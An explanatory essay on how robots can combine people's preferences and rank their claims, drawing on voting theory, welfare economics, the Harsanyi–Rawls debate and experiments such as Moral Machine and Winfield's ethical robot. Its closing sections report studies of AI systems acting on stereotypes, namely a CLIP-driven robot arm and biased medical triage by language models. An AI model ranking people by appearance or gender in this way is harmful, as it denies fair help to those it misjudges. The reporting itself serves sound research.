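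Real groups are less uniform than this, although Feffer and colleagues argue that variety within groups doesn't remove the problem. They also argue informally that the majority doesn't need to coordinate secretly, as long as its members know the groups' sizes and the direction of the average. Visitors to Moral Machine probably had little reason to exaggerate, because the site was set up to study how people decide. The incentive is stronger when answers will control real robots, as the organisers promise in the Open Roboethics Institute's *If a robot can’t share the elevator, should it yield?*. The shortfall under honest reporting doesn't depend on whether people have a reason to exaggerate.

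Taking the median of each weight instead of the average removes the incentive to exaggerate in this model, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Using the weights of one randomly chosen person lets the minority win 30% of disputes on average, and nobody gains by lying. But economists have objected that this leaves too much to chance. If the town's robots drew a new person for every decision, pedestrians could not predict what a robot would do next.

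A different approach is to let minorities block options. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, asked which options a society should consent to. Under one of their rules, a group can block an option if none of its members accept it and they all prefer a large enough share of the other options to it. Smaller groups need a larger share. For example, a group with two fifths of the voters must prefer more than three fifths of all the options to the one it wants to block.

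Suppose again that the residents accept anything they rate 4 or higher. Dev and Eva can block Music because they both reject it and prefer the other two options, which are two thirds of the total. Ana, Ben and Cleo can block Quiet in the same way. Only Eva rejects Film, and she can't block it alone because one person in five would have to prefer more than four fifths of the options, so Film survives. If the rule had only required half the residents to accept an option, Music would also have passed.

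### Can the public be wrong?

One argument for using public opinion is that the car has to act even though philosophers have not agreed on principles that a programmer could write down. Averaging many people's views may also cancel out individual mistakes but, as with votes about facts, it does not remove a prejudice that most people share.

The Moral Machine data contain a likely example. The full experiment gathered about 40 million choices from 2.3 million people. In all 117 countries ranked on its website, people on balance preferred to spare characters of higher social status (Ng and Kasneci, 2026, *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*). Germany's ethics commission on automated driving took a different view in 2017. Its guidelines include the principle that accident algorithms should not use people's personal attributes, according to *Risk Assessment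 of Autonomous Driving* (2026).

Noothigattu and colleagues themselves question whether gender and profession should help determine who lives. They intend the vote only for cases that technical measures and the law don't resolve, and hope to add ethical principles over time. This answers the status example well, since a law could remove status from the calculation. It also gives public opinion a much smaller role, choosing among options that other rules already permit.

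Researchers have since compared AI's judgements with average public opinion. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far language models' judgements in 10,000 crash scenarios are from the human average on nine factors, including social status. On this measure, a model that ignored status would score worse than an otherwise identical model that shared the public's preference.

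People's opinions also depend on the role in which they answer. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes early studies in which people wanted self-driving cars to save as many lives as possible when they answered as citizens, but to put passengers first when they answered as consumers. The article defends such research on the grounds that it informs public debate and legislation before the technology arrives. This use seems safer than programming the answers directly into a car, because legislators can examine a popular preference and reject it.

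Opinion also varies between countries. People in all 117 countries favour saving more people over fewer, but the preference is weakest in Japan and fairly strong in the United States. Ng and Kasneci tested whether four older language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, reflected such differences when deciding whom a robot should help first. In one scenario, the robot could give dementia therapy to three residents or to one. Across 57,600 decisions in four languages, the models' ordering of countries barely matched the human one, with a correlation of 0.09. In nearly half the tests that compared helping a larger group with helping a smaller one, a model gave identical results for all four countries. Ng and Kasneci use the human data to describe opinion, not as a standard of right and wrong, and they don't claim that choices about death are morally equivalent to choices about help.

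### What the survey questions leave out

Moral Machine visitors choose between outcomes that are certain, but a real car has to choose between risks. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* cites the philosopher Patrick Lin's argument that routine decisions, such as how closely to follow another vehicle or how to pass a cyclist, are moral choices about who bears risk. Cars make these choices constantly, so asking the public about them would probably be more useful than asking about rare crashes.

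A missing fact can also change the answer. In Robohub's *Should a carebot bring an alcoholic a drink?*, the Open Roboethics initiative reported that the answers of more than 320 people it polled depended on who owned the robot. A survey with fixed scenarios can include only the facts its designers thought of. In the community workshops behind *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), participants instead wrote down their own concerns about wellbeing robots, such as whether the price would limit who gets help and whether caregivers should explain the robot's role. Designers can use such comments to decide which questions to ask, but a robot can't turn them directly into weights.

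Another remedy is to ask people who know the situation. Some of the researchers behind the Moral Machine voting system also worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that decides which organisations receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many compared up to 100 pairs of options, and models built from their answers predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. A care home could ask its residents, relatives and staff in the same way.

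Large surveys can miss the people most affected. *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (2026) uses data from 17 countries, but the survey excluded anyone who "almost never" drove. That makes sense for studying future users, but using the survey to decide how cars should treat pedestrians would leave out many people who get around on foot. *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (2026) studies people who merely encounter a cleaning robot, but only 10 of its 345 German and Japanese participants were 75 or older.

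Sometimes the robot doesn't need a public average. In *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026), 126 people rated how independently an in-car assistant should carry out various actions. Average ratings were highest for giving weather updates and lowest for starting a film, but opinions varied widely and no level of independence was clearly the favourite. If an action affects only the driver, the assistant can learn what that driver wants.

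A survey can give a robot at an elevator a sensible default, such as asking before it takes the ride. The person waiting can then tell the robot something that no survey covered, such as that she is late for dialysis.

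## How can a robot rank outcomes by how well they serve everyone?

A vote reflects little of how much each person values each option. If the care-home robot knew the residents' utilities for Music, Film and Quiet, it could rank the three outcomes from the whole group's standpoint, which is the first of the two meanings of "social evaluation". It would need a formula to combine the five residents' utilities, and the available formulas differ in how much priority they give the worst-off person.

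### Five rules applied to the lounge

In this table, u₁ is the first person's utility for an option, u₂ is the second person's, and so on up to uₙ. Each rule picks the option with the highest score.

| Rule | Score | Music | Film | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxsum | u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ | 19 | 25 | 21 |
| Maximin | The lowest of u₁, …, uₙ | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Leximin | All utilities, compared from the lowest up | 0, 1, 6, 6, 6 | 2, 4, 5, 5, 9 | 3, 3, 3, 4, 8 |
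| Prioritarian (square root) | √u₁ + √u₂ + … + √uₙ | 8.3 | 10.9 | 10.0 |
| Nash product | u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ | 0 | 1,800 | 864 |

Maxsum, the square-root rule and the Nash product choose Film, while maximin and leximin choose Quiet. None of them chooses Music, which won under majority rule.

Maximin compares only the lowest utilities, so it often produces ties. If Eva rated Film 3 instead of 2, Film and Quiet would tie, although four of the five residents would be better off with Film. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second-lowest utilities, which are 4 for Film and 3 for Quiet, so Film wins. A robot that misjudged Eva's utility by one point when reading her face could therefore choose differently under leximin. The same error would not change the choice under maxsum, because Film leads by four points.

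Prioritarian rules apply a concave function, which rises more and more slowly, to each person's utility and then add up the results. If the function is the square root, for example, raising one person's utility from 1 to 4 counts as much as raising another's from 4 to 9, because each change adds 1 to the total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general form as the sum of each person's utility raised to a power *r* between 0 and 1. The lower *r* is, the more priority goes to people with low utility.

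The mathematician John Nash derived the Nash product in 1950 as a solution to bargaining problems. For a given total, the product is higher when the utilities are more equal, so utilities of 5 and 5 give 25 while 1 and 9 give 9. Ranking options by this product gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the logarithms of the utilities, and the logarithm is another concave function.

In the lounge, Film loses only when the worse-off get extreme priority. Under the Nash product, a small gain for someone at 2 counts twice as much as the same gain for someone at 4. With the steeper function −1/u², it counts eight times as much, and Film still wins narrowly. With −1/u³, it counts 16 times as much, and Quiet wins.

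### What each rule has to compare

Maxsum needs utilities with a common unit, and maximin and leximin need comparable levels. Prioritarian rules need both, plus a common zero. Suppose one option gives two people utilities of 1 and 9, and another gives them 4 and 5. A prioritarian rule that sums the square roots of utilities ranks the second option higher, by 4.24 to 4. If the robot moves the zero by adding 100 to all four utilities, the ranking reverses.

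The Nash product depends much less on whether people's numbers share a scale. Multiplying Ana's row by ten multiplies every product by ten, so Film still wins. Under maxsum, the same change gives Music 73, Film 70 and Quiet 48, so Ana's larger numbers decide the result. A robot that can't tell whether Ana's 6 means the same as Ben's 6 therefore has a good reason to use the Nash product.

However, multiplying utilities requires a meaningful zero for each person. In bargaining, zero is what a person gets if there is no agreement. Suppose each resident gets a utility of 2 from sitting in the lounge when the robot offers nothing, and the robot subtracts that 2 from each utility. Film's product falls to 0 because Eva gains nothing from it, while Quiet's is 12. Music leaves Dev at −1 and Eva at −2, but its product is 128 because the two negatives multiply to a positive. A robot that only compared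 products would choose Music, even though it is the only option that makes anyone worse off than doing nothing. The robot should first remove any option that puts somebody below zero.

The scale can affect the robot's choice as much as the rule does. If the robot rescales each resident's utilities to run from 0 to 1, the totals become 3 for Music, 2.92 for Film and 1.38 for Quiet. Using maxsum, the robot then chooses Music.

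Deschamps and Gevers proved in 1978 that if levels and units are comparable but there is no meaningful zero, a short list of conditions leaves only leximin and rules that rank outcomes by their total, except perhaps when totals tie. Most of the conditions resemble Arrow's and May's. Another is that someone who will be best off whatever happens must not win every dispute. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls argued for years over much the same two options.

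### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

Both men imagined someone choosing without knowing which member of society they will be. In Harsanyi's version, first published in 1953, that person has an equal chance of being anyone and chooses the option with the highest expected utility. In the lounge, an option's expected utility is the residents' average utility for it, so this person would choose Film. In a group of fixed size, the option with the highest average utility also has the highest total.

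Harsanyi also proved a theorem that needs no imaginary chooser. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states its three conditions:

1. The ranking of risky prospects by how good they are for each person obeys the standard axioms of expected utility.
2. The ranking of prospects by how good they are overall obeys the same axioms.
3. A prospect that is at least as good for everybody is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for somebody, it is better overall.

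The overall ranking must then match a sum of individual utilities. Because these conditions look mild, the theorem is probably the best argument for maxsum.

Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark replied that the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem come from choices between gambles, so their sum need not be a sum of well-being. Dev's utilities are 1 for Music, 4 for Quiet and 9 for Film, which means that he finds Quiet exactly as attractive as a gamble with a 3/8 chance of Film and a 5/8 chance of Music. If Dev disliked risk, he might insist on a 3/4 chance of Film. His utility for Quiet would then be 7, and the total for Quiet would rise from 21 to 24, even if he enjoyed a quiet afternoon no more than before.

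Harsanyi answered that people accept bad odds when a prize matters a great deal to them, so their gambles show how much they value things. Greaves instead defends him by arguing that "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory supplied one, so there was no separate quantity for Harsanyi to miss. This seems a fair defence of his use of the word "utilitarianism", but designers who care about how much residents enjoy the afternoon should still check whether the robot's numbers also reflect how residents feel about risk.

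The theorem also guarantees only that suitable scales exist, so the robot cannot use it to decide whether to multiply Ana's row by ten. For that decision, Harsanyi relied on a separate argument about comparing people. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he asks the reader to imagine having another person's circumstances, tastes and life history. For example, someone judging whether a fish-heavy dormitory menu is fair to the students has to consider how much they like fish. He argues that such comparisons make sense because the same psychological laws govern everyone's preferences, and that people make them constantly when they choose presents or divide their time. Ng also defends them in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, although many economists still reject them. A robot could make these comparisons only with a model of how circumstances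 affect different people, and errors in the model would carry over into the totals.

Another objection concerns the second condition. Suppose there is one concert ticket, and giving it to Ana would be just as good overall as giving it to Ben. The axioms of expected utility imply that tossing a coin for it is no better than giving it to Ana. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that the coin toss is better because it gives both of them a chance. A robot that only compares totals would have no reason to toss the coin.

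### Rawls's argument for the worst off

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people agreeing on the basic institutions of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, talents or position. He argued that they would have no basis for estimating how likely they were to end up in any given position, and would not risk a decent minimum for the chance of something better. They would therefore judge each arrangement by how well off its worst-off members would be.

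Harsanyi replied that maximin makes people act as if the worst outcome were certain. Suppose somebody in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or fly to an excellent one in Chicago. The worst outcome of going to Chicago is death in a plane crash, so a person following maximin would take the dull job, however small the chance of a crash. In another of his examples, two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy, and the second has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Under maximin, the second patient gets the drug because that patient is worse off. Harsanyi thought this plainly wrong, because the first patient would gain much more.

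Rawls accepted that his principle could require others to make large sacrifices for the worst off. He thought that overriding the interests of the worst off to increase total welfare would treat them merely as a means. Harsanyi answered that refusing someone a resource they have no prior right to does not treat them merely as a means. He added that if it did, putting one person's trivial need ahead of another's urgent need would treat the second person that way too.

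The lounge has the same structure. Choosing Quiet over Film raises the lowest utility from 2 to 3. Eva gains six points, and the other four residents lose ten in total. Maximin would still choose Quiet if Dev's utility for Film were 900. A rule that ignores the size of other people's losses in this way is hard to defend for a robot that chooses entertainment.

But Harsanyi's examples count against giving the worst off absolute priority. They have much less force against a prioritarian rule, which still differs from maxsum. *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* similarly argues that the case for maximin is not compelling, but that the plain sum is only one of many functions that morality might require people to maximise. In *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, Moehler (2018) argues that the two men disagree because they hold different moral ideals, not simply because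 one of them made a mistake in decision theory. If that is right, a robot's designers can't settle the disagreement with better mathematics.

Rawls also applied his principle to the basic structure of society, and he measured people's positions by "primary goods" such as income and opportunities, not by enjoyment. A designer therefore needs a separate argument for using maximin to choose between Music and Film for an afternoon's entertainment.

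### Choosing a drink for two guests

What people want a robot to do is a different question from which rule is right, but designers need to know the answer. Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, asked participants to choose one of four drinks for a hotel to serve to two guests. Numbers showed how much each guest enjoyed each drink, and every participant made 20 such choices. In one of them, each drink was the best by a different standard, or "metric":

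| Drink | Guests' utilities | Metric that favours it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 and 4 | Equality (the most even split) |
| Second | 5 and 8 | Maximin |
| Third | 4 and 11 | Maxsum |
| Fourth | 2 and 12 | Maximax (the highest utility for any one person) |

Gates and colleagues call the equality metric "inequality aversion". It multiplies the two guests' shares of the total, so an equal split scores highest. They use the term for a standard that a neutral decision-maker applies, whereas behavioural economists use a similar term for how people feel about their own share.

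The task had five versions, each with different participants. The manager was a human or a robot, and in two of the robot versions the guests were friends or strangers. In the fifth version, participants were guests themselves but didn't know which one, as behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. The table shows which metric best described each person's choices.

| Version | People | Maximin | Maxsum | Maximax | Equality |
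|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human manager | 36 | 83% | 3% | 8% | 6% |
| Robot manager | 35 | 63% | 17% | 14% | 6% |
| Robot, guests are friends | 35 | 83% | 9% | 9% | 0% |
| Robot, guests are strangers | 34 | 71% | 6% | 18% | 6% |
| Veil of ignorance | 33 | 48% | 18% | 27% | 6% |

To get these figures, the researchers scored every drink on each metric as a fraction of the best score available in that choice. They assigned each participant four non-negative weights that added up to 1, and a drink's overall score *s* was the weighted sum of its four fractions. They assumed that participants chose each drink with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power *s*. They then found the weights that made each participant's actual choices most likely.

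When the researchers pooled all the answers in a version and treated them as one person's, maximin received a weight of 1 in each of the first four versions. Other metrics could still have mattered. Because *s* lies between 0 and 1, the model can make one drink at most about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as another. If people choose more consistently than that, the model tends to put all the weight on the single metric that explains the most. In those four versions, the chosen drinks also had higher totals and more even splits than random choices would have produced.

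Even so, the weights predicted behaviour fairly well. For the human manager, weights fitted to half the participants on half the choices predicted 73% of the other participants' answers on the remaining choices. Guessing would have predicted 25%.

Behind the veil, the pooled weights were 0.52 for maximin and 0.48 for maxsum. Individually, however, more people followed maximax than maxsum. Drinks with a very high utility for one guest also tend to have high totals, so pooling can make a few people who follow maximax look like supporters of maxsum. One participant wrote that "one of us might as well be very happy", while participants in the other versions more often used words like "fair" and "balanced".

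The veil therefore moved people away from the rule that Rawls expected it to support. This is weak evidence against him, since only a drink was at stake and nobody received one. A statistical test also found no significant difference across the five versions, so some of the variation in the table, including the lower figure for the robot manager, may be due to chance.

In a second experiment, 24 participants made each choice twice for the same guests, and 21 made it three times. Serving the second drink from the example twice gives the guests 10 and 16. Serving the third and then the fourth gives them 16 and 13, which raises the lower total from 10 to 13, although each drink on its own treats one guest badly. Maximin described participants' combined choices better than their individual ones, so they seem to have kept a rough running total. In a third experiment, 60 people chose directly between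 such totals, and maximin best described the choices of 90% of those who saw two-drink totals and 83% of those who saw three-drink totals. A robot that serves the same people every day could keep a similar total, choosing Film today and making it up to Eva tomorrow.

These results come from online workers in the United States, who judged options for only two recipients, with all utilities positive. Gates and colleagues also chose numbers that made the options close competitors, so participants never had to decide whether one extra point for the worst-off guest justified taking 50 from the other. The worst-off person is half of a group of two, but in a lounge of 20, maximin may let one resident outweigh 19 others, and the researchers don't know whether people would still accept it.

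The type of good may matter as well. Gates and colleagues describe a 1984 experiment in which Yaari and Bar-Hillel asked people to divide fruit between two recipients. When the recipients needed the fruit for their health, 82% of participants chose the maximin division. When only taste was involved, 28% did, and 35% chose the highest total. Participants were dividing a fixed supply, whereas a drink or a film is shared. But the contrast suggests that a robot should give the worst off more priority when it distributes medicine or meals than when it picks a film.

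### Choosing television for three viewers

In the early 2000s, Masthoff studied a similar problem in *Group modeling*, using three imaginary viewers, John, Adam and Mary, who had rated ten video clips from 1 to 10. She asked 39 students which clips the group should watch if it had time for one, two and so on up to seven. Seven students followed the highest average exactly. Five followed maximin exactly, and six more followed it almost completely. Another five used what Masthoff calls "average without misery", which removes any clip that somebody rates below a minimum and then picks the highest average. No rule dominated, but many students tried to avoid clips that any viewer hated. Describing Adam as an 81-year-old grandfather made no significant difference.

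Nearly everyone started with a clip rated 9, 9 and 8. It had the highest minimum and the highest product, and tied for the highest total, so their first choice is weak evidence of which rule they were using. Eight students picked a clip rated 6, 6 and 5 before one rated 6, 9 and 7, even though the second clip is at least as good for every viewer and better for two of them. Some said they wanted the ratings to be close together.

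Equality can conflict with helping the worst off. Botan, de Haan and colleagues (2021), in *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation*, proved that when a group judges a set of linked yes-or-no questions, no rule can always achieve both. In their example, a kindergarten teacher who wants all the children to be equally happy with new toys may buy toys that none of them really likes. A robot that only minimised the gaps in happiness between residents could likewise choose an outcome that pleases none of them much.

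In a second experiment, 22 university staff imagined being one of the three viewers and judged how satisfied each would be with sequences that different rules had produced. The Nash product's sequence was the only one for which every judge gave every viewer at least 4 out of 7. Masthoff called the product the most promising rule and proposed dropping maximin from further study. But the sequences from four of the main rules had the same first five clips, apart from their order, and differed only in the sixth:

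| Rule | Ratings of the sixth clip (John, Adam, Mary) |
|---|---|
| Nash product | 10, 3, 7 |
| Maximin | 6, 6, 5 |
| Average without misery | 4, 9, 5 |
| Highest total | 10, 1, 10 |

The comparison therefore rests on one clip and seven or eight judges per sequence, which is too little evidence to establish that the product is better. It does show a weakness of maximin, whose last clip did not delight any of the viewers. Judges often gave low marks because a viewer had not been shown a favourite clip.

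The judges' answers also fitted better on the assumption that the difference between a 9 and a 10 is larger than that between a 6 and a 7. If people use rating scales this way, a robot that takes square roots of raw ratings shrinks the differences that viewers care about most. It should convert ratings into utilities before applying a prioritarian rule.

Utilities can also change while the robot is using them. In Masthoff's third experiment, students rated their interest in seven news items, then imagined seeing a report of a deadly fire in their university building and rated the items again. Average interest fell for all seven. For an earthquake in Bulgaria, it fell from 5.5 to 4.0. If a robot plans a whole afternoon from one set of ratings, those ratings may therefore be out of date by the second activity.

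### Setting a minimum for everyone

Average without misery protects the worst off while still taking everybody else into account. MusicFX, which chose background music for a company gym, used a version of it and then picked at random among the top stations, favouring the more popular ones, so that the same station didn't always play. Gates and colleagues cite a 1987 experiment by Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey in which participants choosing behind a veil of ignorance preferred a similar rule, which was to maximise average income as long as nobody fell below a set minimum.

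For a shared activity, this seems more sensible than pure maximin, because small differences in the lowest ratings no longer override everything else. However, the choice of minimum can decide the outcome. If the lounge robot rules out anything that somebody rates below 2, it eliminates Music, and Film wins on total utility. If the minimum is 3, only Quiet is left. Whether the robot should allow Film depends on why Eva rated it 2. If she finds the film dull, the others can reasonably watch it, but if it frightens her, the robot should choose something else.

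## Whose request should come first?

Suppose the care-home robot can carry only one thing at a time. Ana asked for a newspaper ten minutes ago, Dev has just asked for his painkillers, and a nurse wants clean towels. The robot has to rank their claims, which is the second meaning of "social evaluation". It could use any of seven common priority rules:

| Who goes first | What the robot must know | Who loses |
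|---|---|---|
| Whoever asked first | When each person asked | People who are slow to ask, or who fall ill after others have asked |
| Whoever has the most urgent request | How fast each person's situation will get worse | People with serious but stable problems |
| Whoever has the greatest need | How badly off each person is without help | People with small needs, even if helping them takes seconds |
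| Whoever has the most authority | Each person's role and its limits | People without a role, such as visitors |
| The youngest, or the oldest | Everyone's age | Anyone of the wrong age, whatever their need |
| Whoever deserves it most | Who did what, and who was to blame | People at fault, and people the robot wrongly blames |
| Whoever wins a lottery | Who has a claim at all | People with a stronger claim and worse luck |

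The person who needs the most help may not be the one who needs it most urgently. A resident with severe arthritis may need more help than anyone else in the home but can safely wait five minutes, while a healthy resident who is about to trip over a cable needs help immediately.

Age is a poor way to decide who goes first in most of a robot's work. One can argue for the young because they have had fewer years of life, or for the old out of respect, and in a care home nearly everyone is old. Age is more useful as evidence of something else, such as how long a person can comfortably stand. A lottery suits claims that are about equally strong, like those in Diamond's example of the single concert ticket, but not a choice between bringing one person painkillers and another a newspaper.

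Desert, or helping the most deserving person first, seems the least suitable rule for a robot, because the robot would have to judge who is to blame. Yet many people want robots to follow it. *Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023) describes an accident in which two drunk motorboaters crash into a fisherman's boat, and a lifeguard has time to save either the pair or the fisherman. In the first experiment, 216 Finnish-speaking adults rated the lifeguard's decision on a 7-point scale. When the lifeguard was a robot, saving the fisherman scored about one point higher than saving the two motorboaters. When the lifeguard was human, the difference was only 0.3 points and could have been due to chance. In a later experiment, where all the victims were equally innocent or equally to blame, people preferred the robot to save the larger number.

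The participants knew who had caused the crash because the story told them. A real robot would see three people in the water.

### Strict orders and weights

A robot that uses several criteria can apply them in a strict order, comparing people on the most important criterion and using the next one only to break ties. It can also weight the criteria, convert them into points and add them up, so a large advantage on a minor criterion can outweigh a small disadvantage on a major one.

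In this example, the robot rates need in whole numbers from 0 to 10. Ben wants a biscuit, Eva has chest pain, Ana has a dry throat and Dev has a slight headache. The strict order ranks people by need, then by waiting time. The weighted score adds 10 points for each level of need and 1 point for each minute of waiting.

| Resident | Need | Minutes waited | Place under strict order | Weighted score | Place under weights |
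|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0 | 105 | 4th | 105 | 1st |
| Eva | 10 | 0 | 1st | 100 | 2nd |
| Ana | 2 | 40 | 3rd | 60 | 3rd |
| Dev | 3 | 0 | 2nd | 30 | 4th |

With these weights, Ben's biscuit comes before Eva's chest pain, which is wrong. The strict order avoids that mistake but treats Ana badly, because she will never get her glass of water if people with slight headaches keep asking for help.

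Large enough weights can imitate a strict order. If nobody ever waits more than 240 minutes, a weight of 241 points per level of need ensures that waiting never outweighs need. This works only because need comes in whole levels. On a continuous scale, two people's needs might differ by 0.001, and a long enough wait could outweigh that difference under any fixed weight. Under a strict order, the same difference would decide who goes first, and waiting time would hardly ever count. Strict orders therefore work best with a few broad categories. The care-home robot could always put emergencies first and use weights for everything else.

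A robot can also apply a strict order to the residents themselves. In the choice between Music, Film and Quiet, that order alone then decides the result. If Ana comes first, the robot plays music. If Dev comes first, it shows the film, and if Eva does, it keeps the lounge quiet. Nobody below first place has any influence, since none of the three is indifferent between options. (Maximin also gives somebody absolute priority, but that person is whoever would be worst off, not a resident chosen in advance.)

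When the robot adds up utilities, it can favour one resident by giving that person's utility extra weight. Dev needs none, because Film already has the highest total. Quiet wins once Eva's utility counts about 1.7 times as much as anyone else's, but Music beats Film only when Ana's counts more than seven times as much.

### Saving one of two

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) built a robot that strictly ranked humans above itself. The small wheeled robot headed for a goal on the far side of a virtual hole. A similar robot, which could not detect the hole, played the part of a human. Every half second, the first robot simulated about 30 possible moves, looking ten seconds ahead for each, to predict what would happen to both robots.

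The researchers illustrate the rule with four moves. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means falling into the hole.

| Robot's move | Danger to the robot | Danger to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If every move leaves the human equally safe, the robot chooses one that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it chooses the move least dangerous for the human, which here is ahead right, even though that means a collision. In the trials with one "human", the robot succeeded every time by driving close and triggering the other machine's obstacle avoidance, which turned that machine away from the hole.

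The researchers then added a second "human", equally far from the hole. In 33 runs, the robot saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. The robot had time to save one, as Winfield explains in Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), but it sometimes set off towards one, detected the other, changed course and reached neither. Its rule gave the two equal priority, and it chose again every half second regardless of its earlier choice. The successes depended largely on chance, since small differences in starting position or timing could lead the robot to detect one machine's danger first.

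Winfield and colleagues had deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two, because they thought ethicists should choose the rule. However, almost any rule would have been better than none. The robot saved 22 of the 66 "humans" in these runs, so on average each had a one in three chance of being saved. If it had instead tossed a coin at the start to pick one "human", ignored the other until the first was safe, and reached its choice as reliably as it did in the trials with only one "human", each would have had at least an even chance.

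Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the experiment as a simulation on a grid of 25 squares, so that software could check every possible course of events. Their program works through a list of parties in order of priority. It keeps only the actions that do least harm to the first party, then narrows those down in the same way for the next. The physical robot had used a weighted sum whose weights imitated this kind of priority order.

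The check proved that whenever the robot detected a human in danger and had a clear path to them, that human did not fall in. It could not prove that no human would ever fall in, because the hole sometimes blocked the robot's path. Only the second human ever fell in. Nobody had programmed a preference between the two humans, but the robot's first move always took it to the same corner, which left the hole between it and the second human. A robot may consistently favour one person even without a rule for choosing between people.

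### When the mother gives the orders

Rules based on authority are common in homes, where somebody usually owns the robot. Robohub's *Should a home robot follow what the mom says?* (2021) describes a competition to design a robot helper for a household of a single mother, a teenage daughter, a baby and a dog. The daughter's boyfriend might also use the robot. Four graduate students from the University of Toronto entered a design called JEEVES, which put preventing harm first and otherwise followed the mother's priorities. For example, it would not deliver alcohol while she was out or hand her gun to anyone else.

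The organisers polled 172 people about the design. Around 43% thought it dealt effectively with the ethical problems, while many of the rest were undecided. About 60% disliked its assumption that the mother's intentions and choices are always good. One respondent asked what would happen if two parents disagreed, and a judge asked what the robot should do if the mother was drunk. Fewer respondents wanted the robot to consider the daughter's or the boyfriend's point of view. Respondents therefore seem to have objected mainly to the mother having unlimited authority, rather than to her being in charge.

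The public also disagreed with the designers about which principle should come first. More respondents seemed to value privacy than physical safety. The organisers suggest that people may not believe a home robot can hurt anyone, or may worry about data breaches. If the first explanation is right, the poll is a weak reason to rank safety lower.

The judges' other examples show how hard it is to write a strict order in advance. If the mother buys her daughter jewellery that the baby could choke on, should the robot deliver it while the baby is in the room? If an armed thief breaks in, should it still refuse to give the daughter the gun? JEEVES sorted objects into harmless items, hazards and personal possessions, but the jewellery is both a possession and, when the baby is nearby, a hazard. The designers could limit the mother's authority to particular matters, such as alcohol for minors, and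 name somebody to take over when she is unfit to decide.

### Does the robot have a claim of its own?

Making a delivery robot wait at an elevator may inconvenience the person expecting the delivery. Babel, Hock and colleagues (2024), in *The Human Behind the Robot*, tested whether people take that person into account. They gave 86 participants 11 written scenarios and asked how likely each participant was to let the machine go first. When a self-driving car wanted the same parking space, the average likelihood was 29% if the car was empty and 49% if it was full, although an empty car may be on its way to collect someone. For a telepresence robot, which lets a distant person take part through a screen, the average was 14 percentage points higher when somebody was connected to it.

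The highest average, 83%, was for a robot already ahead of the participant in a food queue. Some people applied "first come, first served" to machines without thinking of them as equals. Others gave machines no claim at all, including a 61-year-old man who wrote, "The robot can wait. I am a human."

People are more willing to let a robot go first if it asks. In the elevator experiment described earlier, Babel and colleagues found that 34% to 48% of participants, depending on the group, would give way to the robot if it said nothing, compared with 62% to 83% after a polite request and 50% to 65% after a command. In one group that received a polite request, 68% would give way to the robot, but 86% said they would do so for a human courier who behaved the same way. The comparison is loose because participants saw the robot on video and only imagined the courier. Still, some of the reluctance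 seems to be about robots rather than the delivery.

The most defensible rule is probably to give a robot the same priority as the person it is working for. An urgent delivery of medicine could then go ahead of somebody carrying shopping, but a routine parcel could not. The rule should count people rather than robots because, as Babel and colleagues point out, if every robot had equal rights, somebody who owned several might accumulate extra rights. A robot that pushes ahead could harm someone who can't stand for long, so it should ask first and accept a refusal.

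### Ranking people by how they look

A robot may have to rely on its camera to judge need or urgency. Some of what it sees is relevant, such as a wheelchair or a bleeding hand. The danger is that it will also guess at things a face can't show.

Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022), in *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, tested a simulated robot arm that used CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions. They put photographs of faces on blocks and gave the robot commands such as "pack the doctor block in the brown box". Nothing in the photographs showed anyone's job or character, so the right response was to do nothing, which the robot did in only a third of trials. Across 1.3 million trials, it packed blocks with men's faces 50% of the time and blocks with women's faces 40% of the time. When told to pack the "criminal", it chose Black men 10% more often than white men, according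 to TRT World.

Newer models often refuse such questions. *‘Make this face look gay’* (KhudaBukhsh, 2026) reports that two image models from OpenAI and Google would not say whether a person in a photograph was gay. But they complied with more than 97% of requests to redraw people with or without a criminal record, and another AI system could detect systematic differences between the two sets of faces. The models evidently still contained the stereotype they refused to state. KhudaBukhsh also describes a study of four models in which impressions from faces influenced decisions about employment and investment. A robot choosing whom to serve first would be making a similar decision, and might never be asked the kind of direct question that models refuse.

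Language models can show bias from a text description alone. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave three models the same symptoms, including a persistent headache and blurred vision, and changed only the patient's age and gender. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent 96.7% of young men to the emergency room but only 6.7% of young women. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figures were 23.3% and 0%. At 65, the gap disappeared. The models tended to diagnose young women with a condition that is more common among women of childbearing age, so gender was relevant, but a young woman whose symptoms came from a brain tumour could be told to wait.

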